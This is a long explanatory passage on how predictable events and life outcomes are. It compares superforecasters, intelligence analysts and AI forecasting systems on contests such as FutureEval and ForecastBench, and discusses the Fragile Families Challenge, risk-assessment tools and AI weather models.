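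A commenter on their review adds that analysts specialise, and that nobody knows whether those in the market were forecasting in their own fields. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The market also had few traders, which makes prices less reliable. The comparison therefore shows that the analysts' market was less accurate than it could have been, but not that the analysts themselves were poor forecasters. Still, it is surprising that volunteers without classified information could match the analysts' market. Either that information had little bearing on these questions, or the market's prices did not reflect it well.

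Analysts do better in some studies of their ordinary work. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and converted phrases such as "likely" into numbers where they could. The resulting 2,013 forecasts had very good calibration and discrimination but were underconfident, so moving them closer to 0% or 100% could have improved them without any new information.

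Written reports are hard to score, however. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* relied on readers to estimate the probability that each of 41 intelligence reports implied. Yagudin and colleagues cite David Mandel's objection that the readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and correlated closely with the accuracy of the readers' own forecasts. The scores may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy as much as the analysts'.

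The wording of intelligence reports may waste information. In 2015 the US National Intelligence Council recommended a scale of seven verbal categories for probability, from "remote" to "almost certainly". Superforecasters' probabilities became significantly less accurate when rounded to the nearest 10%, which is a finer scale than the seven categories. If an analyst can tell a 12% risk from an 18% risk, the report loses that distinction when both fall into the same category.

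Few studies have compared forecasters with specialists outside intelligence work. In the best one that Yagudin and colleagues found, skilled forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

### Does the skill last over longer horizons?

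Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so the 300-day result does not directly measure the accuracy of forecasts for the next decade. Kokotajlo thinks the evidence shows that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

Even within the tournament, the superforecasters' relative advantage was smaller when they forecast further ahead. In the second-year table, their error was 73% lower than untrained individuals' in the last week of a question, but 46% lower in the first week. The absolute difference stayed at about 0.10 points, while everyone's error was larger at the start. The table covers only weeks and months, so extending the trend to decades would be rash.

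Some of superforecasters' skill should hold up over longer horizons than the rest. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within ten years and no available fact improves on this estimate. A careful forecaster says 20% and has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Another forecaster, swayed by the latest headlines, is equally likely to say 10% or 50% and has an expected score of 0.21. The careful forecaster scores better despite being no better at telling which events will happen. Superforecasters could therefore keep an advantage over pundits who overreact to news, even where the ceiling on accuracy is very low.

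The project's method of finding talent also works badly for long-range questions. The researchers could identify superforecasters because dozens of questions closed each year. With ten-year questions, they would have to wait a decade for the first scores, and the forecasters would get almost no feedback to learn from. A person's accuracy on short-range questions might predict their accuracy on long-range ones, but that would have to be tested separately.

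### How close the best forecasters are to a limit

Typical forecasters were clearly far from the limit of accuracy. Superforecasters answered the same 140 questions with access to the same news, and their error was 0.11 points lower than that of untrained individuals. The untrained forecasters' error was therefore at least 0.11 points above what was attainable, a gap of more than half their total error. They could have closed part of it with under an hour of training and more of it by talking to other people. But they were volunteers with limited time, and matching the superforecasters would also have taken much more work.

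A steep improvement in superforecasters' scores from year to year would suggest that they had not reached a limit, but the apparent fourfold improvement in Sotala's preprint probably comes from comparing easy, late forecasts with an average over many stages. The preprint gives their score as 0.25 at the end of the first year and 0.07 by the end of the second, or 0.125 and 0.035 on the scale used here. The second-year score of 0.035 is for forecasts made in the last week before a question closed. Their forecasts from the first week scored 0.125 that year.

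Several results, however, suggest that accuracy was levelling off. Extremising did not improve the superforecasters' combined forecasts. In the tournament's fourth year, the company's chief data scientist found no significant difference between a prediction market made up of superforecasters and the best weighted poll of all the forecasters. These very different methods may have reached about the same accuracy because they were near a ceiling, or because they relied on the same news and many of the same people and so missed the same things. If they missed the same things, a rival with other sources or ways of reasoning could still do better, which makes the recent contests with AI systems informative.

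According to the model of bias, information and noise, removing all the superforecasters' remaining noise and bias would reduce their expected error by only a little over a fifth. The rest of the error comes from missing information. Some of that information was available to anyone who knew where to look or how to interpret it, but the model also includes information that did not yet exist when the forecasters answered. Because the model cannot separate the two, it does not give the maximum attainable accuracy.

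One first-year question shows why some error would remain. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with a deadly confrontation, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. The trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues (2014) wrote that nobody knows how close their research is to the "optimal forecasting frontier".

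## AI systems against the best human forecasters

Comparing the best human forecasters with AI systems is one way to check whether the humans are close to the limit of attainable accuracy, because AI systems can read far more than a person and may make different mistakes. In mid-2025 the best AI systems were clearly less accurate than top human forecasters, but by the summer of 2026 they were about equally accurate.

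### How an AI forecasting system works

A typical system is a large language model inside a program that makes it do research before it answers. One of the most successful comes from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for documents on each, and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

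The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simpler bots, which get a summary of the news and one set of instructions. Metaculus tells the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the question could resolve yes and one way it could resolve no. It also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. Superforecasters work in much the same way, so people and bots may reach similar accuracy partly because they use similar methods.

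For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked a commercial system from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8, and put the chance at 7%. A rival system from Preseen put it at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at 5% to 10%. All three could share the same mistake, and nobody will know until 2040 whether these were good forecasts.

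Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks AI systems' main advantage is how much research they can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville argues that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, so a system that can do the analysis needs less judgment. If he is right, AI could reduce the largest part of superforecasters' remaining error, which Satopää and colleagues attributed to missing information.

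### Ten professionals against ten bots

The most direct comparison is FutureEval, a series of tournaments that Metaculus runs. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of them. The organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. They picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. They then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

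On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability the humans gave to it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. If the Pros gave the outcome 70%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it 69%.

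| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four tournaments, then nearly closed the gap by the fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 93.5% of the time. The interval in the table's last row, roughly calculated from that p-value, is consistent with a real lead of up to about six points for either side.

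Individual Pros did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. These rankings use total points, which penalises bots that skip questions. One of Preseen's bots finished fifteenth in the spring, although it averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered, close to the best Pro's 25.3.

Better research programs probably explain part of the bots' improvement. Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten in every earlier tournament and won the one in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Metaculus also compared 65 of its own bots, which used essentially the same instructions with different models. A newer model made little difference in this test. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 points and the company's older o3 model scored 8.5, a difference that could easily be chance.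 Developers have since released much stronger models.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs a benchmark called ForecastBench that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute reported that entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

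Harford gave the scores in October as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for standard language models. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The score is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The superforecasters' score corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and ordinary people's to 0.138.

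The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while today's AI systems answer newer questions. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. Teamwork made ordinary forecasters more accurate in the Good Judgment Project, so superforecasters might well have been more accurate if they had worked as a team and could discuss and revise their forecasts.

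Warren Hatch of Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to a contest against superforecasters on the same questions, at the same time and with the same information. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus's Pros are not superforecasters, so FutureEval doesn't provide this comparison. Good Judgment had also cited the Pros' large lead over the bots in past tournaments, but Metaculus has since published much closer results for 2026.

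Copying is another concern, because forecasters on ForecastBench can see the current market price for half of the questions. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9.

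Dominus then compared 527 forecasters with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was demonstrably more accurate. The test is slightly harsh on the forecasters because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the prompts. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating the market. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, compared with 0.100 for the market.

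The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so they and the AI systems both started from the crowd's forecast and improved on it a little. Their similar scores on these questions are therefore weaker evidence of a common limit on accuracy than similar scores from independent forecasts would be.

### The Metaculus Cup and market profits

AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. No AI had won it before, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026, reprinted from The Economist). On 20 August, eight days before the next season began, a bot led with 661 points, but people were second and third with 621 and 588.

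De Neufville compares Cup results to exhibition matches. Points add up over the season, so it helps to answer every question, which is easier for a bot than for someone with a job. With many entrants, the winner also needs some luck. Many top forecasters already use AI for research, so their results don't reflect human judgment alone.

Some developers report large profits from trading on AI forecasts. One founder told Alexander his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction exchange. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but both figures come from the founders themselves, and people whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it.

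The Kalshi profit is equivalent to doubling the initial stake almost 16 times, or about once every two weeks. If the report is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation unless a few very risky bets produced most of the gain. The profit would show that many prices on the exchange were wrong in ways a machine could detect. A trader can also profit by reacting to news faster than others, or by trading in neglected markets where prices are poor. The profit would therefore show that the system beat other traders, who may be much less accurate than a team of superforecasters.

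Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with market prices on US interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, and its explanations cited market prices as an important source. Good Judgment says that superforecasters did better. Its example is a rate cut in September 2025, which they had put at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But raising a correct forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006, and one such success does not show that certainty was justified.

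### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

No contest has yet contradicted Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems have finished first, but without a clear lead over a strong human team. We would expect such a tie if people are already near the limit of attainable accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued.

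The trend still makes their prediction look riskier than it did in 2025. The bots were 20 points behind the Pros in the middle of that year, and they are now close enough that a modest further improvement would put them ahead.

One possible standard for a meaningful lead is the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people on ForecastBench, where the superforecasters' Brier score is about 30% lower. An AI lead even half that large would be hard to dismiss. The lead would also have to appear on geopolitical questions, because bots may do best where data is plentiful. In FutureEval's spring tournament, the bots led on numerical questions and trailed on yes-or-no questions, although the comparison included only 21 numerical questions.

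### Two readings of parity

A near tie between AI and the best human forecasters in a single season could mean that both have reached the same limit on accuracy, or that AI is still improving and is only temporarily level with people. If they share a limit, near ties would continue in later seasons. If AI keeps improving, it would pull ahead, as chess computers did after being briefly level with the world champion in the 1990s.

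The latest change in the FutureEval scores is too uncertain to show whether the bots have reached a ceiling. They gained 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 but only one more by the summer. The confidence intervals imply that the true summer change, relative to the Pros, could be anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about eight.

The differences between the two teams' forecasts also indicate that at least one team was short of the ceiling. If both had reached it with the same information, they would have given the same probability on every question, and every head-to-head score would have been zero. In the spring, the scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, roughly the difference between forecasts of 70% and 58%.

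By this measure, there is little room for improvement. A team whose forecasts differed that much from the best possible ones would lose only about two points per question on average. But the calculation leaves out mistakes that people and bots share, which could be much larger.

If AI systems kept a lasting lead over human teams on the same questions, it would show that the teams had not reached the limit of attainable accuracy. Establishing such a lead would take a large contest. If results varied as much as they did in the spring, organisers would need more than 600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of two points. The Forecasting Research Institute has planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which will at least replace the 2024 scores.

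Shrinking gains from more computing power would suggest that forecasts are near the limit of attainable accuracy only if people did no better. The company Vaticinus Research (2026) studied 25 rounds of ForecastBench in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* and found that leading models added almost no information to the market price, and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. In the one round with human forecasts, superforecasters added far more, so the models had stopped improving on this measure well below what was attainable. Cassi's later results suggest that a better research system can get past such a plateau.

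De Neufville thinks AI systems still forecast well below the accuracy they could reach, because some of their faults look easy to fix. For example, they cannot always read web pages that people can, and he expects their forecasts to improve when this is fixed. He thinks other faults, such as overconfidence and mistakes in applying probability, will be harder to fix, but probably not impossible.

### Conditional questions and AI progress

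Most contest questions are about whether something will happen within a few months, but decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they chose a particular policy. AI systems have been worse at these conditional questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant drop in accuracy on them. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

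Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal the effect of a policy. A recession might follow an opposition victory because a weak economy had helped the opposition to win. Researchers cannot rerun the election with a different winner. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Performance in the game could show whether a system distinguishes causes from associations, though success there would not guarantee success in politics.

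Long-range questions will take years to score, and results on short-range ones may not carry over to them. If AI systems matched people on questions about the next few months but were much better on conditional or long-range ones, the tie would reflect the kind of question used in today's contests rather than a general limit on forecasting.

The best forecasters had clear room to improve in predicting the progress of AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028. The best systems had roughly matched it by July 2026.

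Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that it would have worked fairly well to assume that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. He could choose that rule after seeing the results, and many of the forecasts depended on the same underlying trend, so they were not independent tests. Still, others made more accurate forecasts at the time, so some of the superforecasters' errors on this subject were avoidable.

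## How predictable the outcomes are at all

One way to look for the limit of predictive accuracy is to give many researchers the same detailed data, let them use any method, and see how accurate the best predictions are. In the best-known test of this kind, researchers tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

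*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest based on the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and the children, tested the children, and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the data contained 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. Social scientists had chosen the questions and published more than 750 journal articles using the answers.

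In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families when a child was 15: the child's grade point average, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams could learn from the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

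The score was R², the proportion by which a model reduced the mean squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. Zero means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

A model with only four variables did almost as well as the best entries. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The model beat many of the 160 entries, some of which used complicated machine learning on thousands of variables.

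An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, close to the 0.44 that the best formulas achieved for job performance. The scores near 0.05 are much lower, but R² is hard to interpret for uncommon events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the rates among the families the teams learned from as 21% for job loss, 23% for job training and 6% for eviction. Suppose that half of all families have a 1% risk of eviction and the other half an 11% risk. A model that assigned every family its correct risk would have an R² of only 0.04, although its AUC would be 0.72. It would identify the families with 11 times the risk of the others, which might help a housing charity decide whom to contact, even though 89% of those high-risk families would keep their homes.

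The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. All the teams tended to fail on the same families, mostly those whose child had unusually high or low grades or those that had gone through an uncommon event such as eviction.

The choice of method therefore made little difference, but the teams may not have reached the highest attainable accuracy. They all learned from the same families, and only 2,121 of those had a recorded GPA. A real pattern could have been too faint for any team to find in so few cases. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. Salganik and colleagues limit their conclusion to these six outcomes, this group of families and these data.

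### Why some children defied prediction

To find out what the data had missed, some of the organisers went back to 40 of the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, report 114 interviews about the children's lives. They deliberately included many children whose GPA was far above or below the best model's prediction; that model had an R² of 0.19. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, to avoid steering the family towards an explanation.

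Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into learning error, which a better model could remove, and irreducible error, which is the variation in outcomes among children with identical records. The algebra for the Brier score divides error into the same two parts. The interviews mainly help explain irreducible error.

Some of the variation came from events after the last interview at age nine. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood with married, employed parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. A boy called Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs under his parents' supervision, but for one term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15 for that term, on a scale from 1 to 4, and he reported 1.75.

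Other causes already existed by age nine, but the survey did not cover them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, and an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. Her GPA was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04.

The survey measured some facts too crudely. At age nine, Hennessey told an interviewer that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. In the later interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model predicted a GPA of 2.71, as it might for any child with similar records and a distant mother, but Hennessey's was 1.25.

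These explanations are persuasive, but the families gave them after the fact. Some children who lose a father continue to do well at school, and many teenagers play video games without failing. The interviews show that the records omitted plausible causes, but not how much more accurate the predictions would have been with them. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved accuracy. Charles's case also suggests that part of the error came from measuring his grades in a single bad term. He got top grades in the years after ninth grade, so his average over several years would probably have been closer to the prediction.

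### Suicide, violence and police tools

Researchers have also had limited success in predicting harm. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Spittal and colleagues found that machine learning predicted suicide and self-harm no better than older risk scales. When an outcome is rare, even a useful model is hard to act on. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 patients die by suicide within a year, and that a model flags 1,000 patients, including 25 of the 50. The flagged patients have nine times the risk of the others, but 975 of them would not die by suicide that year, and half of the suicides would be among patients the model did not flag.

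Police officers use risk tools to decide, for example, which victims of domestic violence need protection. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies of 28 such tools, covering about 256,000 people. The pooled AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the outcome. The lowest was for violence by a partner, which the tools were most often used to predict. With an AUC of 0.64, if one case led to violence and another did not, a tool ranks the wrong one as riskier more than a third of the time. Some newer and more carefully built tools did much better, so predictions can be more accurate than the average for existing tools.

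Research on machine learning reports much higher figures, but few are trustworthy. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, found 40 models with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.98. They rated 82% of the 38 studies at high risk of bias, and only three had tested a model on people from another place or period.

Guidelines recommend at least 20 violent cases for each candidate variable in a model of this kind, but half of the models in the 2025 preprint by Kozhevnikova and colleagues had fewer than ten, so they could easily have fitted chance patterns. In six studies, information used to make the prediction may also have been part of the definition of violence, which would make the outcome look far more predictable than it was.

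These reviews therefore leave the ceiling uncertain, and it could be higher or lower than the scores suggest. Overfitting may have inflated a score of 0.98, and a score of 0.64 may be low because it came from a short questionnaire that a police officer filled in at the scene. Machine learning may also have only tied with the older suicide scales because both lacked the same facts, such as what happened to patients after they left hospital.

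### How weather forecasts got past their supposed limits

Weather forecasting shows that an estimated limit on prediction can be wrong. Meteorologists long assumed that day-by-day forecasts could not work beyond about two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Chaos does limit forecasts, but forecasters had not reached that limit. Forecasts have kept improving for decades, although Heninger and Johnson suspect that steady gains have required exponentially more computing power.

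AI models have recently sped up this progress. *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on past weather and an expert database of tropical storms. On average it gains more than 24 hours over other leading models, so its four-day forecasts are about as good as their three-day ones. Its developers say hurricane forecasting previously took about a decade to improve that much.

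The company's model also beats human experts at forecasting storm tracks. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September the model's five-day forecasts for the 2026 season had errors as much as 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center. It had also beaten the center at most time ranges in 2025. The two were about equally accurate at forecasting storm strength. The center's forecasters see the output of many models before they decide, but they deliberately change their forecasts slowly because officials planning evacuations need steady advice. Part of the 30% gap therefore comes from their choice to give up some accuracy for steadiness.

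The success of these models surprised theorists as well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models learn from about 40 years. The estimate assumed forecasters would search the archive for a day almost identical to today and see what came next, much like the table lookup in the coin-toss study. A neural network learns a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and it can apply what it learns about storms in one region to similar storms elsewhere. People had taken the estimate as a limit on all learning from data, but it applied to the method of matching past days.

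Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that leaving out detail also helps. Small, fast disturbances in the air can grow and spoil a forecast of the larger pattern. AI models are usually trained on coarse-grid data spaced several hours apart, so they learn the average effect of these disturbances without tracking each one. The AI model Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. When the researchers ran each version on its own, the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0. The one-hour version also makes 24 times as many predictions in a row to cover the same period, so its errors have more chances to build up.

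Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They ran Google's GraphCast model from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and used a computer to make small changes to the recorded starting weather until the forecast matched what actually happened. These changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. They cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of runs with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

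This method cannot yet be used to forecast, because finding the right starting point required knowing the outcome. Some of the changes also compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the adjusted starting conditions, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also note that small errors grow more slowly in such models than in physical simulations. A long forecast may therefore be easier to repair in the model than in the real atmosphere. The experiment weakens the case for a fixed two-week limit, but it does not show that anyone could forecast the weather a month ahead.

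AI models are also weaker where the past is a poor guide, as with extremes that nobody has recorded before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models did. On ordinary storms, AI models have a large lead. Chalumeau and Renard (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one AI model forecast location better than Europe's main physics-based system for 90% of the storms they examined in 2025, though the AI models still had problems with intensity.

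### Predicting lives from national registers

Weather forecasters can draw on known physical laws and decades of measurements from all over the world, which researchers predicting family life lack. National registers come closest to giving social scientists data on a similar scale. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) describes life2vec, a model built from Danish records of health, work and income. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. The researchers first trained the model to fill in hidden events and to identify whether events were in the right order, then to predict particular outcomes, such as early death and personality traits.

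Early death was far from fully predictable even with registers covering a whole country. *ASCENDgpt* (2025) reports that the registers cover more than six million people and that life2vec scored 0.41 for early death. The score is a type of correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, and is similar to the correlation of 0.45 for GPA in the Fragile Families Challenge. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because they concern different outcomes and a yes-or-no prediction discards information about degrees of risk.

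Newer models need data on fewer people. *LifeSentence* (2026) combines a language model with surveys that followed about 65,000 people, and it beat traditional models across a set of 18 tasks. The paper concludes that the order of events in a life contains far more information than earlier analyses had extracted. If so, the earlier models were below the highest attainable accuracy, but the better scores do not show how far below. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) instead generates whole careers and life histories, including when each event happens and how long it lasts, so that researchers can simulate what might have happened under other circumstances.

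Language models can also use records, such as essays, that regression equations could not. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, they predicted the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays those people had written, which had been archived for decades. The predictions were about as accurate as those based on genetic data or expert assessments, or better.

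### Three limits, and what intelligence could do about them

Three things can limit accuracy in these cases. There may be too few past examples to learn from, the relevant facts may never have been recorded, or the outcome may not yet be settled when someone makes the prediction.

The best model in the Challenge explained 19% of the variation in children's grades. Suppose that a perfect rule could explain 30% from the existing records, and that complete knowledge of every child at age nine could explain 50%. Both figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Better modeling of the existing records could then add 11 points and better records another 20, while the remaining 50 would depend on what happened after age nine.

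Greater intelligence could help most with the shortage of cases. A model given 12,942 facts about each of 2,121 children cannot learn by trial and error which combinations matter. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert picked 1,000 facts and allowed them to interact only in pairs, the model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate. A predictor with better background knowledge could rule out most of these in advance. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that human experts have such knowledge about children's lives, and consider it unclear whether anyone ever will.

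Better methods overcame a shortage of cases in weather forecasting, where 40 years of records turned out to be enough. In a recent example, almost all of the improvement came from method. Europe's main AI weather model forecast the tracks of storms well in 2025, but according to Lowry its forecasts of their strength were worse than historical averages. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that Claude Fable 5, a language model, designed and built in a few hours after a few instructions from one scientist. The correction made the forecasts competitive with the best in use, and Lowry reports that in tests on the 2025 storms it cut the errors in strength to a third of their previous size.

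Missing facts are harder to make up for by reasoning. A clever predictor can sometimes infer one fact from another, or find it in an essay that nobody had analysed, but reasoning about Lola's survey answers could not have revealed the neighbour who got her ready for school, because somebody would have had to ask. A more intelligent predictor could help choose the questions and could conduct far more interviews than a research team can afford. In weather forecasting, *WeatherNext 3* (2026) improves on earlier models partly by using raw satellite images and readings from weather stations, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts directly from such observations.

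More facts about each person can also make learning harder, because each new question divides people into smaller groups and a model needs more cases to learn how the answers relate to the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues therefore warn that adding facts without adding people could make predictions worse. Collecting data about people also faces obstacles that collecting satellite data does not, since families may refuse to answer and the law may forbid using what they say.

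Intelligence helps least when the outcome is not yet settled. Bella's records at age nine could not have shown when her father would die. If his medical records were available, a better predictor might have known that he had a raised risk of dying, which would have improved the forecast slightly. Otherwise, the main way to improve a forecast is to make it later. A forecast made a month before the end of term, when Charles was already in the basement, would have been much easier than one made six years earlier.

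Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that cutting the errors in the measurements a weather forecast starts from to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. More precise measurement would probably help less with forecasting world events, because many of the decisions that will settle them have not been made. This may be one reason AI systems have so far only matched the best human forecasters.

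### Acting without an accurate forecast

People usually want a forecast so that they can act on it, but they can often act well without one. Charles's mother had not predicted that his grades would collapse, but when she noticed, she ended the lessons in the basement, and his grades recovered. Lundberg and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to pay less attention to accuracy and more to whether a decision improves people's lives. For example, a court that cannot tell which defendants will forget a hearing can send all of them a reminder.

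Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay made the same point about superintelligence. One suggested that people would ask a well-behaved superintelligent adviser for plans rather than predictions of unpredictable events, and that it would choose plans that did not depend on such predictions. Another observed that people already manipulate one another very successfully without foreseeing exactly what the other person will do, so the unpredictability of brains offers little protection against manipulation.

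Preparing for several outcomes can provide some of the benefit of better prediction, but it may provide none if preparation is expensive. Suppose a town has a 30% chance of a flood that would do $10 million of damage, and barriers costing $2 million would prevent it. Without barriers, the expected loss is $3 million, so always putting them up saves the town an average of $1 million without any forecast. With a perfect forecast, the town would put them up only when a flood was coming, at an average cost of $0.6 million, and would save another $1.4 million. If the barriers cost $4 million, always putting them up would be worse than doing nothing, while a perfect forecast would still save $1.8 million.

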